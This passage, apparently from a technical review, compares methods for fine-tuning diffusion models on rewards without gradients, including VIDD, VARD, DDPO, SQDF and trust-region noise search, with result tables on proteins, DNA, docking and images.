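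Finally, the available gradient must have a weakness. When the reward is smooth, its gradient is exact and the chain is short, using the gradient normally takes fewer samples. On the wide ramp, it took 110 samples, against 580 with reward values alone. Onoda and colleagues' test can detect jumps in the reward, and a large batch of reward values can reveal bias in the gradient if the direction estimated from them differs from the gradient's. A surrogate can be checked by measuring its accuracy on outputs the model produces during fine-tuning.

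When the gradient fails badly, reward values can work better even if the other conditions favor gradients. With the step reward in 1,000 dimensions, 271,000 samples give a usable direction, while the gradients are all zero and give none. If the reward were smooth, gradients would have a large advantage in that many dimensions.

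## Can value-weighted sampling be used to train the model?

Value-weighted sampling repeats its search for every output. Distillation avoids this by training a student model to imitate a teacher, which here is a value-weighted sampler. The student starts as a copy of the reference model. After training, it generates each output in T ordinary denoising steps, with no extra candidates or reward calls.

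### From sampler to training loss

The most literal way to distil SVDD is to let it select one of M candidates at a state x_t, record the choice, and train the student to make that step more likely. The program has already calculated the probability of selecting each candidate, however, so it can train on all of them and use those probabilities as weights:

maximise Σ_m w_m · log p_θ(x_m | x_t), with w_m = exp(v̂(x_m)/α) / Σ_j exp(v̂(x_j)/α)

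The average gradient is the same, but the random selection no longer adds noise. The sampler has become a weighted likelihood.

Reward-weighted maximum likelihood reaches the same objective by projecting the soft-optimal policy onto the network with the forward KL divergence. The two methods estimate the weight of a step differently. Plain reward weighting finishes the output and uses exp(r(x_0)/α), which is correct on average but noisy. Distillation uses an estimate of the value at the half-finished state, which varies less but may be wrong. In the two-step toy case at α = 0.5, single completions from state B give weights of 1, 7.39 or 54.6, while an exact value function gives 6.55 every time.

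### One round of VIDD

Su and colleagues developed value-guided iterative distillation (VIDD) for rewards without gradients. It uses the reference model, a student, and a teacher that starts as the reference model and changes only occasionally. Each round has four steps.

1. Generate complete paths, using the teacher model with probability β and the reference model otherwise (the roll-in).
2. From each state x_t on a path, draw one new next state x̄_{t−1} from the teacher model (the roll-out).
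3. Estimate the values of x̄_{t−1} and x_t with the posterior-mean approximation, by scoring the teacher model's best guess at the finished output.
4. Update the student to increase log p_θ(x̄_{t−1} | x_t), with weight exp([v̂(x̄_{t−1}) − v̂(x_t)]/α).

Every K rounds, a copy of the student replaces the teacher model.

VIDD differs from the tutorial's reward-weighted algorithm at each stage. Its roll-in mixes in reference paths to explore more widely. Its weights use the change in estimated value over one step instead of the reward of a completed output. Subtracting the old value stops states with a high estimated value from dominating the batch. Its target changes whenever the teacher does, while the tutorial's target stays fixed.

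For proteins, the best guess is the most probable amino acid at each position. Su and colleagues also tried averaging the rewards of four sampled guesses. This quadrupled the number of reward calls but lowered the final reward on one protein task from 0.91 to 0.78. They suggest that a few random guesses of mixed quality give a weaker signal than one good guess.

The algorithm as written scores two states at every step, so it makes about 2T reward calls per path, whereas reward weighting on finished outputs makes one. The docking task uses 1,000 denoising steps, 1,000 updates and a batch size of 1,024. If each item in a batch were a full path, training would take about two billion docking runs. The program presumably trains on only a few steps of each path.

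### What the refresh does to the target

In the toy case, refreshing the teacher helps but requires another round of training. The reference model is the first teacher, and the student fits each teacher's weighted steps exactly before becoming the next teacher. The most probable output from both A and B initially has reward 0, so the first teacher gives the two states the same estimated value, and the student improves only the last step. After the refresh, the most probable output from B has reward 1, so the second teacher gives B a higher estimated value than A.

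| Distribution | P(reward 0) | P(reward 1) | P(reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After the first teacher | 0.815 | 0.101 | 0.083 |
| After the second teacher | 0.353 | 0.092 | 0.555 |
| After the third teacher | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.969 |
| Tilted distribution, α = 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 |

Refreshing the teacher carries information about the reward back to earlier steps, but it also compounds the tilt. With the second teacher, the student overshoots the tilted distribution, and with the third it nearly collapses.

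In the DNA experiments, 2,000 updates with K = 5 give about 400 successive teachers. If the student matched each one exactly and the values were exact, the final temperature would be α/400. Five gradient updates fall well short of an exact match, so the real tilt is smaller and can't be calculated from α alone. The temperature α sets how strongly each teacher is tilted toward high reward, while K, the learning rate and the stopping time together determine how far the student ends up from the reference model. Including reference paths in the roll-in does not restore the link between α and that distance, because they affect which states the student trains on but not what it learns in those states. They did increase diversity in one of the protein tasks.

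Su and colleagues' results include the collapse. They trained a model to design proteins that bind to PD-L1 or IFNAR2, two human proteins, and reported checkpoints with a diversity score of at least 0.5. Without that condition, the reward rose from 0.91 to 0.96 for PD-L1 and from 0.51 to 0.83 for IFNAR2, but diversity fell to 0.0006, so the model produced nearly the same protein every time. The diversity threshold therefore guarded against collapse, as a KL penalty normally would.

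The best refresh interval varied without a clear pattern. For PD-L1, the reward was 0.70 at K = 5, 0.19 at K = 20 and 0.91 at K = 50. For IFNAR2, the reward was highest at K = 5 (0.51) and fell to 0.12 at K = 50. Each setting has only one result, so some of these differences may be variation between training runs. A chemist with a new target will probably need to try several intervals.

### Results on proteins and docking

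Su and colleagues compared VIDD with three other ways of fine-tuning on a black-box reward. Standard fine-tuning is plain reward-weighted training on finished samples from the reference model. DDPP trains the model so that the probabilities of its paths match reward-weighted targets. DDPO is Black and colleagues' policy-gradient method, which uses PPO. For best-of-N, they used N = 32 for β-sheets and docking and N = 128 for binders.

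In the table, pLDDT is the structure predictor's confidence in each protein's shape, and ipTM is AlphaFold's confidence in how the two proteins fit together. Both run from 0 to 1. All figures are medians, and higher is better.

| Method | β-sheet share | pLDDT of β-sheet designs | ipTM, PD-L1 | ipTM, IFNAR2 | Docking to PARP1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 7.2 |
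| Best-of-N | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 10.2 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 7.8 |
| DDPP | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 7.9 |
| DDPO | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 8.5 |
| VIDD | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 9.4 |

VIDD has the highest score of the fine-tuning methods in every column. Its lead over DDPO in β-sheet share is negligible, but the structures of its proteins are predicted with much more confidence. For IFNAR2, its ipTM is twice DDPO's, though its designs are less varied (a diversity of 0.52, against 0.72). VIDD also scored higher on pDockQ, a separate estimate of binding quality, with 0.42 against 0.24 for PD-L1 and 0.12 against 0.05 for IFNAR2. pDockQ also relies on predicted structures, so it is not fully independent evidence.

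VIDD outperforms best-of-N except on docking. There, the best of 32 molecules from the unchanged model scores 10.2, while a single molecule from the fine-tuned model scores 9.4.

Standard fine-tuning trains the model toward a fixed tilted distribution, while VIDD's target keeps shifting toward higher reward, so the large gap between them does not show that value weights are better than reward weights. A fair test would update the teacher in the reward-weighted version the same way VIDD does.

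The optimised molecules remained realistic by most measures. All 512 in the sample were valid, distinct and new. Their Fréchet ChemNet distance from real molecules was 4.9, compared with 13.0 for the reference model's own molecules. They were also more probable under the reference model. The share of stable molecules rose from 32 to 46 per cent, but DDPO reached 58 per cent.

### DNA and the comparison with reward gradients

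The reward in the DNA task is a neural network that predicts enhancer activity, so the task allows a comparison with DRAKES, which backpropagates through the reward. Su and colleagues trained two such networks on different parts of the data and used one for fine-tuning and the other for the activity scores below. A separate classifier predicted whether the DNA would be accessible in liver cells, a property that active enhancers usually have. The last column compares the frequencies of three-letter sequences with those in natural enhancers.

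| Method | Predicted activity | Predicted accessible | Three-letter correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 1.17 | 9% | 0.83 |
| DDPP | 5.33 | 31% | 0.88 |
| DDPO | 7.38 | 9% | 0.40 |
| DRAKES, no KL penalty | 6.44 | 83% | 0.31 |
| VIDD | 8.28 | 82% | 0.16 |

VIDD reached the highest activity without using the gradient. The accessibility test suggests this is more than over-optimisation, since almost none of DDPO's sequences passed it despite their high activity scores. VIDD did worst on the three-letter correlation. Su and colleagues interpret this as a sign that VIDD discovered new and effective sequences, but only a laboratory experiment could distinguish that from a fault shared by the predictors. The correlation is also hard to interpret as a measure of drift, because the unmodified reference model scores −0.15.

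An earlier version of the paper reported more moderate results for VIDD, with an activity of 7.44, 90 per cent of sequences accessible and a correlation of 0.51. VIDD exceeded DRAKES on activity in both versions, but the naturalness of its sequences changed a great deal between them.

The held-out test was also sensitive to the settings. The share of accessible sequences was 0 per cent at K = 1, 82 per cent at K = 5 and 5 per cent at K = 10, although activity stayed between 7.1 and 8.3. Raising α from 1 to 2 lowered activity from 8.28 to 7.26 but raised the accessible share to 98 per cent, so someone who cared about real enhancers might well prefer the model trained with α = 2.

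These results show that training with reward values can match training with reward gradients on a sequence task, but not that VIDD is more efficient, because Su and colleagues do not compare the methods at equal numbers of reward calls or equal computing time. They expect gradient methods to have the advantage.

### VARD

VIDD gets its values from the reward function and never differentiates them. *VARD* instead trains a differentiable value network, so that the denoiser can learn from gradients even when the reward has none. It first trains the network V by Monte Carlo regression on the final reward. Fine-tuning then takes one denoising step with the student and one with the reference model from the same x_t, and maximises

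V(x_{t−1}) − η · ‖x_{t−1} − x_{t−1}^pre‖²

where η sets the strength of the penalty. (The printed formula has the wrong sign on the penalty and would reward departure from the reference model.) The gradient passes through V and one denoising step, so the program never has to store a whole chain. The value network keeps training as the student changes.

If V is nearly linear over one step, the best student mean is μ_pre + ∇V/(2η). The gradient form of value-weighted sampling uses μ_pre + (σ_t²/α) · ∇v, so *VARD* in effect distils that sampler into the model, with a temperature of α = 2ησ_t². A constant η therefore gives a temperature that changes with σ_t. With η = 1, the temperature is 0.5 where σ_t = 0.5 and 0.02 where σ_t = 0.1, which allows much larger departures from the pretrained model, measured in nats, late in generation. *VARD* also learns the average reward rather than the soft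 value, so it would not reach the tilted distribution exactly even with a constant temperature.

The tests with black-box rewards are encouraging but limited. A protein model that had produced almost only helices began to produce β-sheets after 30 updates. An image model learned to produce smaller or larger JPEG files in 200 updates, although the smaller files came from blurrier and less varied images. Neither test includes a competing method for comparison.

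The numerical comparison uses HPSv2, a differentiable model of human preferences. *VARD* scored 0.359 on new prompts, compared with 0.354 for the best version of DRaFT, 0.343 for ReFL and 0.247 for DDPO. However, for human-preference rewards the value network started from the reward model and needed only a few updates, and a docking program cannot provide that starting point. *VARD* names the value network's accuracy as its main limitation, along with the memory a second network requires.

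### Learning the h-transform

The correction that all these methods try to learn has an older name in probability theory, Doob's h-transform. The transform makes a random process end in a chosen distribution by adding the gradient of log h to its drift, where h(x_t) is the expected final weight starting from x_t. If that weight is exp(r/α), then h = exp(v_t/α) and the correction is ∇v_t/α, which the gradient form also uses.

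Denker, Padhy and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Importance Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, learn this correction from the model's own samples without letting the target drift. Their program generates paths with the current model and gives each one the weight

exp(r(x_0)/α) · p_pre(path) / p_θ(path)

The method accepts each path with probability min(1, weight/c), choosing c so that a fixed fraction of paths is accepted, and trains the correction on the accepted outputs with the usual denoising loss. Computing the ratio of path probabilities takes almost no extra time because it uses quantities the sampler has already computed.

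This ratio keeps the target distribution fixed, which VIDD gives up with its refresh. Suppose a model in the toy case already generates the tilted distribution at α = 0.5. The rare output has a reward factor of 54.6, but the model now produces it about 25.9 times as often as the reference model did, so its weight is 54.6/25.9 = 2.11. The other two outputs have the same weight, so the program accepts all three equally often and the model doesn't change. Weights based on reward alone would tilt the distribution again.

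Denker and colleagues prove that a round of training never worsens the KL-penalised objective if the model is fitted exactly. In a two-dimensional test with 25 clusters, their method reproduced the target proportions, while reward-only weighting collapsed to the best cluster. When they steered a model of handwritten digits towards even or odd numbers, the reward was lower than with direct optimisation of the objective (−0.88 against −0.07), but the samples were much closer to real examples (a Fréchet distance of 110 against 199). With Stable Diffusion and the prompt "a green rabbit", the average ImageReward score rose from −0.18 to 0.67, but some images came out with oversaturated colours.

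Computing the weights requires only reward values, but the network in these experiments also took the reward's gradient at the posterior mean as an input. A black-box version would have to omit that input, and how well it would perform is unknown. A later version of *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* adds super-resolution and stresses that the method does not differentiate the reference model's score function. That is a separate requirement from differentiating the reward.

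*DOHF* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) does use black-box rewards. At a noisy state, it draws M candidate next states, quickly estimates the finished output from each and scores those estimates. The weighted average of the candidates' noise gives an estimate of ∇ log h, much as in path-integral control, and the student learns to add this correction to its velocity. The estimate is very noisy for an image, but training averages it over many states, which a sampler steering a single image cannot do. The sampling model is gradually updated toward the student, so the training target changes, as it does in VIDD.

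Updating the sampling model during training helps when good outputs are rare. In one test, the desired cluster held 1 per cent of the reference distribution. A value network trained only on reference samples raised that share to 15 per cent after 2,000 updates, while Guo and colleagues' method raised it to 100 per cent after 200. The exact target share was essentially 100 per cent, so the first method had failed to learn the value function. But nearly every output in the cluster had a reward close to 1, so repeated tilting could do little harm here, and the test could not have revealed that problem.

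In a second test, the task was to generate 12-by-12 tables of whole numbers with given row and column totals. When the sampling model was allowed to change, it collapsed to nearly identical tables. Guo and colleagues then kept it fixed at the reference model, and the average error in the totals fell from 0.80 to 0.21, compared with 0.38 for guidance with a value network. They attribute the advantage to sampling that adapts towards the target, but a fixed sampling model does not adapt, so the better result here must come from something else, such as the way their algorithm estimates the correction.

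One experiment used value-weighted sampling to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with rewards from three image-scoring models. The fine-tuned model was tested on GenEval, which was not part of the reward. After 2,000 updates it scored 44 per cent, compared with 49 for DiffusionNFT and 36 for Flow-GRPO. Adding classifier-free guidance raised the score to 63 per cent but doubled the number of network passes per image.

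### Fine-tuned models as proposals

A fine-tuned model can also supply better candidates for further sampling. When Su and colleagues generated 32 molecules with the VIDD model and kept the best, the median docking score rose from 9.4 to 12.1, compared with 10.2 for best-of-32 with the reference model. For the same protein, Li and colleagues reached 11.4 using SVDD with posterior means, but this took about 10,000 docking calls per molecule, while best-of-32 takes 32 once the model is trained.

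The gain depends on how much variety the fine-tuned model has left and on how good the reward is. In the earlier version of the paper, best-of-32 sampling for DNA raised activity only from 7.44 to 7.63, and the share of accessible sequences fell from 90 to 81 per cent.

Selecting by reward from a fine-tuned model tilts a distribution that training has already tilted. Suppose training has reached the tilted distribution at α = 1 in the toy case, and a sampler then selects with weights exp(r/0.5). The inverse temperatures add to 1 + 2 = 3, so the result is the tilted distribution at α = 1/3. The best output then has a probability of 60 per cent instead of the intended 26 per cent.

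Multiplying each weight by p_pre/p_θ corrects this. Sequential Monte Carlo can apply the ratio one denoising step at a time, which takes an extra pass through the reference model at each step. The fine-tuned model then affects the sampler's efficiency but not its target. In the toy case with a target at α = 0.5, drawing candidates from the model trained at α = 1 raises the effective sample size from 12.5 to 54 per cent, even though that model's distribution is only part of the way from the pretrained model's to the target.

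## What do direct comparisons show?

In 2023, a policy gradient clearly beat reward-weighted training with the same number of reward calls. In later experiments, several methods with a similar weighted loss learned faster than policy gradients over denoising steps, which suggests that the loss was not the main reason for the 2023 result. A fair comparison would match reward calls, computation and distance from the reference model, but most of these experiments match only one of the three.

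### Reward-weighted regression against DDPO

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with reward-weighted regression and with DDPO, their policy-gradient method. One reward favored small JPEG files, another favored large ones, and the third was an aesthetic score based on 176,000 human ratings. The prompts were names of animals. They plotted reward against the number of reward calls, since scoring is often the slowest part of a practical application. DDPO did clearly better than reward-weighted regression on all three rewards.

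The methods did different amounts of training for the same number of reward calls. The table shows what their settings imply for 50,000 reward calls. The last row assumes that reward-weighted regression trains at one noise level per sample, as pre-training does.

| | Reward-weighted regression | DDPO (PPO version) |
|---|---|---|
| New samples per round | 10,000 | 256 |
| Rounds | 5 | 195 |
| Network updates | 2,000 | 780 |
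| Training passes | 256,000 | 2.5 million |

DDPO therefore trained on much fresher samples and made about ten times as many training passes. It also subtracted each prompt's average reward, so it pushed the model away from images that scored below that average. Reward-weighted regression could not do this because its weights were never negative.

To test the effect of fresh samples, Black and colleagues divided the samples for reward-weighted regression into more, smaller rounds. Adding rounds improved the results up to a point and then worsened them, and no setting matched DDPO's final reward. However, they fixed the number of updates per round at 400, with 128 samples per update. That is about five passes through the data when a round has 10,000 samples and 51 when it has 1,000, so overfitting could explain the decline.

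Exponential weights and a filter that kept roughly the top tenth of samples gave similar results, though in theory they should have differed greatly. If the rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, one exact round of exponential weighting at the temperature used, 5, raises the mean reward by 0.2 standard deviations, while the filter raises it by 1.75. The similar results suggest that the main limit was the network's fit in each round rather than the weights.

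Black and colleagues instead blamed the use of a bound on the likelihood, which DDPO avoids by using the exact probability of each denoising step. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the bound from the effects of differences in sampling, training passes and negative weights.

The experiment also did not compare the methods at equal distance from the reference model, and DDPO had no KL penalty. After long enough DDPO training with larger file size as the reward, the model produced only noise. In another test, the reward came from a vision-language model that judged whether images showed the right number of animals. The model trained with DDPO learned to put text resembling the number in the image, such as "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles. The reward curves therefore show which method raises the score fastest, but not which gives the best outputs at a given distance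 from the reference model.

### DDPO against DPOK and guidance

DPOK, a policy-gradient method from the same year, includes a KL penalty. Black and colleagues compared it with DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using four prompts and ImageReward as the reward. DDPO scored higher after 20,000 reward calls. But DDPO had no KL penalty, so this result is weak evidence about which method gains more reward for a given departure from the reference model. Black and colleagues also took the DPOK scores from the DPOK paper, which trained a separate model for each prompt, while they trained one DDPO model on all four.

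The aesthetic score, which was not used in this training, began to fall within 25,000 reward calls for the prompt "four wolves in the park", but not for the other prompts. The fall was an early sign of over-optimisation.

A smaller test compared DDPO with universal guidance, which steers a frozen model using the reward's gradient at the posterior mean. This makes guidance close to the gradient form of value-weighted sampling. For 50 images of a wolf, the average aesthetic score was 5.95 without steering, 6.14 with guidance, and 6.63 with DDPO after 20,000 reward calls.

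Guidance took almost two minutes per image on an A100 processor, compared with four seconds for the fine-tuned model. Generating 20,000 training images at four seconds each takes about 22 hours. Training on all 50 steps brings the total to roughly 89 hours by the pass counts above. The fine-tuned model saves 116 seconds per image, so its total time, including training, falls below that of guidance after about 2,800 images. The test did not match the two methods on computation or distance, and it used only one prompt and one guidance setting.

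### Training on finished images

Choi and colleagues separated the effects of the training objective, the likelihood estimate and the sampler, which earlier comparisons had mixed together. Using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they found that exact step probabilities worked worse than a bound on the likelihood in other methods. This suggests that the bound doesn't explain the poor results of reward-weighted regression.

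Flow-GRPO estimates the likelihood from the denoising steps, while the alternative uses the denoising loss on the finished image. The alternative gave better results in less time with every objective tested, and the choice of objective mattered much less than the choice of likelihood estimate. One objective was a plain policy gradient that subtracts the group's mean reward and omits PPO's limit on the size of updates. That limit made a negligible difference to final performance in these experiments.

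This result weakens Black and colleagues' explanation, because a policy gradient based on the denoising loss amounts to reward-weighted regression that allows negative weights. It therefore suggests that frequent new samples and negative weights matter more than exact likelihoods.

Advantage weighted matching and DiffusionNFT also train on finished images. By the training times given earlier, DiffusionNFT reached a GenEval score of 0.95 about 2.3 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, and Choi and colleagues' method was twice as fast as DiffusionNFT. These figures measure only GPU time, so they do not show which method needs fewer reward calls or stays closer to the reference model.

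The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. The model scored 0.24 before training because Choi and colleagues had switched off classifier-free guidance. With guidance, the same model scored 0.63 on a sample of GenEval prompts in Passaro and colleagues' study of endpoint reward fine-tuning. Guidance alone might therefore have produced more than half of the rise from 0.24 to 0.95.

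### Finite-difference flow optimisation

McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, use pairs of similar images to find a direction of improvement without a reward gradient. For each prompt, the program generates two images from the same initial noise, with small random changes along the way. It scores both and calculates

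(r₂ − r₁) · (x₂ − x₁) / (mean squared difference between the images)

It then trains the velocity at every step of both paths to move the output in this direction. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, and the second image differs from the first by 0.2 and −0.1 but scores 0.05 lower. The mean squared difference is 0.025, so the formula gives −0.4 and 0.2, which points towards the better image. Swapping the images flips the signs of both the image difference and the score difference, so the result stays the same.

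The method assumes that if a change improves the finished image, it also helps when applied to a noisy state. This is not always true, but McAllister and colleagues argue that it usually holds for images because generation adds detail to a layout already present.

One experiment compared the new method with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Both methods made the same number of network and reward evaluations per round and used no KL penalty or classifier-free guidance. One reward combined PickScore with a vision-language model's judgement of whether the image matched its caption. The new method reached the same combined reward 19 times as fast with 40 sampling steps, and five times as fast with 10. Flow-GRPO's official code has large overheads, but the new method still had an advantage in an estimate that removed overheads from both methods.

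The new method was faster, but at equal reward the two methods had lost about the same amount of diversity. Flow-GRPO's images developed grid-like patterns late in training, while the new method's colours became too saturated if training continued far beyond 200 rounds.

McAllister and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time. The scores in the table come from OneIG-Bench, a separate test of how well images match their prompts.

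| Version | After 200 rounds | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.1 | 79.6 |
| Flow-GRPO with the new sampler | 76.7 | 82.9 |
| Full finite-difference method | 82.1 | 84.3 |
| Finite difference replaced by reward gradient | 81.5 | 83.7 |
| Reward gradient sent back through the sampling steps | 66.7 | 68.8 |

The new sampler alone accounts for half of the improvement after 200 rounds and almost three quarters of the improvement in the highest score. Flow-GRPO's disadvantage therefore came largely from how it added noise, not from its use of a policy gradient.

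The fourth row is a rare direct comparison of reward values with reward gradients, using the same model, reward and training procedure. Replacing the finite difference with the true gradient brought no improvement, possibly because the difference between two generated images is a realistic change, while a reward gradient may include changes that raise the score without improving the image. The test covers only one reward and measures prompt alignment rather than the reward itself.

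In a wider comparison on PickScore, the method reached 23.76 after 400,000 images, the best result of any method tested. The baselines included reward-weighted regression, but only an offline version that could not learn from new samples.

McAllister and colleagues also used a person's choices as the reward, which certainly has no gradient. One of the researchers compared 3,200 pairs of images over about four hours, and they trained the model on these choices in 50 rounds. They showed example images from this run but reported no scores.

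### Endpoint gradients at nearly equal reward

Passaro and colleagues compared their simple endpoint method, SERF, with four other methods at nearly equal reward. The experiment shows how much methods can differ even when they reach similar rewards. It does not test training with a black-box reward, because all five methods use reward gradients.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore for up to 300 updates and chose the checkpoint closest to a score of 23.45. The table gives averages over three training runs. ImageReward was not part of the training reward. The Fréchet distance again measures drift from the reference model's images.

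| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | Fréchet distance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model with guidance | 21.54 | 0.97 | – | 0.128 |
| DRaFT with noised copies | 23.42 | 1.04 | 221 | 0.063 |
| VGG-Flow | 23.37 | 1.09 | 181 | 0.102 |
| Adjoint matching | 23.31 | 1.43 | 192 | 0.059 |
| Reward score matching | 23.42 | 1.15 | 173 | 0.097 |
| SERF | 23.45 | 1.21 | 145 | 0.095 |

DRaFT and SERF had almost the same PickScore, but DRaFT's images were less varied and much further from the reference model's. A plot of reward against training time would not show this difference. For the same improvement in PickScore, SERF used 1/8 of the GPU time of adjoint matching and 1/23 of that of VGG-Flow. However, adjoint matching had a much higher ImageReward score than SERF, and VGG-Flow's images were slightly more varied.

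Another test may help in choosing between the two versions of reward-weighted maximum likelihood. Reward score matching trains on the noisy states that generation passes through, while SERF adds new noise to the finished image and trains on that. When Passaro and colleagues changed only this choice, training on newly noised images gave a better trade-off between reward and quality. Reward-weighted training on finished outputs also adds new noise to them, but nobody has shown that the benefit carries over to reward weights.

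SERF reached a PickScore of 23.45 using at most 19,200 images, at 64 images per update. In McAllister and colleagues' experiment, Flow-GRPO reached 23.43 after 864,000 images, 45 times as many. This suggests that gradients can save many reward calls when the reward is smooth, but the experiments differ in too many ways to measure the saving. In particular, SERF used classifier-free guidance, which raised its starting score from 19.84 to 21.54.

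### DRaFT against policy gradients

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared DDPO with two reward-gradient methods, DRaFT and ReFL, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One reward was the aesthetic score, which is differentiable. DDPO had about the same running time as the paper's own method, SQDF, but did not reach the scores of the gradient methods and quickly lost diversity.

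DRaFT and ReFL reached high aesthetic scores, but their images became less varied and matched their prompts much less closely. SQDF includes a KL penalty, so Kang and colleagues also added one to DRaFT and DDPO and ran each method at three penalty strengths. At similar rewards, SQDF usually kept better prompt alignment and diversity. Comparing several penalty strengths is much more informative than using one setting per method, because it shows how much quality each method loses at a given reward. Kang and colleagues did not plot reward against KL divergence.

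Like *VARD*, SQDF turns the gradient form of value-weighted sampling into a training method, but it does not need to learn a value network. It takes one denoising step from a stored noisy state and estimates the finished image with a consistency model, a network that goes from a noisy image to a clean one in a single step. It then differentiates the reward at this estimate and uses the gradient to train the denoiser.

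SQDF also multiplies the reward by γ^(t−1), with γ = 0.9 in the aesthetic experiments, because estimates from very noisy states are unreliable. With 50 steps, the reward has 0.6 per cent of its full weight at the first step of generation. The KL penalty keeps its full weight, so the effective temperature at the first step is about 175 times as high as at the last. SQDF's objective therefore does not correspond to the tilted distribution for a single temperature.

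### A limited number of reward calls

Kang and colleagues also treated the aesthetic score as a black box and allowed 15,360 reward calls. SQDF and SEIKO used these calls to train a surrogate. SEIKO, the method from *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, backpropagates the surrogate's reward through the generation steps. The third method, PPO with a KL penalty, used the true scores directly.

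Both surrogate methods corrected the surrogate with new measurements over four rounds, using 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 calls. Both added a bonus for uncertain images. One version measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several surrogates (bootstrap), and the other used an upper confidence bound. The table gives averages over three runs, with tests on six animals that were not in the training prompts.

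| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO, confidence bound | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SQDF, bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| SQDF, confidence bound | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |

With the same number of true reward calls, both surrogate methods, SEIKO and SQDF, reached much higher aesthetic scores than PPO. But only SQDF kept a good ImageReward score, and without that measure SEIKO would appear almost as good.

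The test probably makes surrogates look better than they would for docking. The aesthetic score is a linear function of an image's CLIP representation, and the surrogate is a small neural network that takes a CLIP representation as input, so the score is very easy for it to learn. Docking scores have no such simple form, and 15,360 examples may not be enough to predict them accurately.

The methods did not use equal computation or stay equally close to the reference model. SQDF made 20 policy updates in each round and SEIKO made five. The KL coefficients were 1 for SQDF, 0.01 for SEIKO and 0.2 for PPO. SEIKO's poor prompt alignment may therefore come partly from its weak KL penalty. PPO's result is also uncertain because its ImageReward had a standard deviation of 1.30 across the three runs.

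### Searching for good initial noise

*Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026) leaves the model frozen and searches directly for initial noise that leads to a high reward. This is possible because the initial noise determines the output if the sampler adds no noise after the start. The method does not estimate the value of half-finished outputs.

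1. Spend about 20 per cent of the evaluation budget on random initial noise, and use the best few draws as the centres of search regions.
2. Create new candidates by changing a random selection of the numbers in each centre. The region's size limits the changes.
3. Generate and score the finished outputs.
4. Enlarge a region after repeated improvements and shrink it after repeated failures.
5. Move the centres to the best noise found so far in any region, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

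The program needs only the final reward, and it can score a whole batch in parallel.

Schweiger and colleagues tested the search on images, small molecules and proteins. On text-to-image generation, it did better than simpler noise searches that used the same compute, and better than methods that search over the noise at every sampling step. When compute is limited, scoring complete outputs may therefore work better than relying on rough estimates from intermediate states.

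They tried using a surrogate to predict the reward from the initial noise, but it did not help much. A small change in the noise can affect the output in complicated ways, so the reward is harder to predict from the noise than from the finished image, which Kang and colleagues' surrogate used.

The search maximises the reward and does not target a tilted distribution. Freezing the model does not guarantee realistic outputs, because repeated changes can make the initial noise unlike any used in training. One of the image models starts from 65,536 random numbers, whose squares sum to 65,536 on average, with a standard deviation of 362. If a region has sides of length 0.5 and half of the numbers change, one step raises the expected sum by about 683, or almost two standard deviations. Several successful steps would move the sum far outside its normal range unless the program rescaled the noise.

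### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares reward-weighted training with value-weighted sampling using the same model, reward and budget. The closest figures are the PARP1 docking scores given earlier, 11.4 for SVDD with posterior means and 7.8 for plain reward-weighted training, which come from separate experiments. SVDD made about 10,000 docking calls for every molecule, so the difference may reflect the budget more than the method.

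A fair test would fix the number of finished molecules and count every docking call, including those used in training. Suppose a chemist wants 1,000 molecules and can run 100,000 calls. A sampler could use 100 calls per molecule, enough for best-of-100 or for *CoDe* to choose among ten candidates ten times. Fine-tuning could use 64,000 calls for training, leaving 36 per molecule for best-of-36 sampling from the fine-tuned model. The test would also need to run each method at several temperatures, so that it could match the methods on distance from the reference model as well as reward.

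### The tutorial's recommendations

In their 2024 tutorial, Uehara and colleagues recommend reward-weighted maximum likelihood for rewards that are accurate but have no gradient. They also say that distribution-constrained methods such as this one are most useful when the reward is unknown and has to be learned from data. These recommendations are in tension because the constraint is less useful when the reward is accurate.

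The first recommendation can still make sense because reward-weighted training uses little memory and needs neither a reward gradient nor a value network. But PPO has the same advantages, and Black and colleagues' results are evidence against reward-weighted regression with large batches and no negative weights. Choi and colleagues' results support a modified version that trains on finished outputs, collects new samples often and allows negative weights. However, allowing negative weights removes the simple link to the tilted distribution that made the original method attractive.

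Constraining the model has more support when the reward is learned. In Kang and colleagues' test, SEIKO's weak KL penalty did not prevent a sharp fall in prompt alignment, while SQDF kept alignment high. The methods differ in several other ways, so the penalty may not fully explain the result. Neither method is reward-weighted maximum likelihood, so the result supports limiting distance from the reference model, but not using reward-weighted maximum likelihood in particular to do it.

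The tutorial's table also rates reward backpropagation as computationally efficient. The newer experiments support using a smooth reward's gradient, but not necessarily sending it through the whole generation process. SERF, which uses the gradient only at the finished image, stayed closer to the reference model than DRaFT did at the same reward. In McAllister and colleagues' test, sending the gradient back through the sampling steps lowered the best alignment score from 83.7 to 68.8.

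## Do the same methods work for language models?

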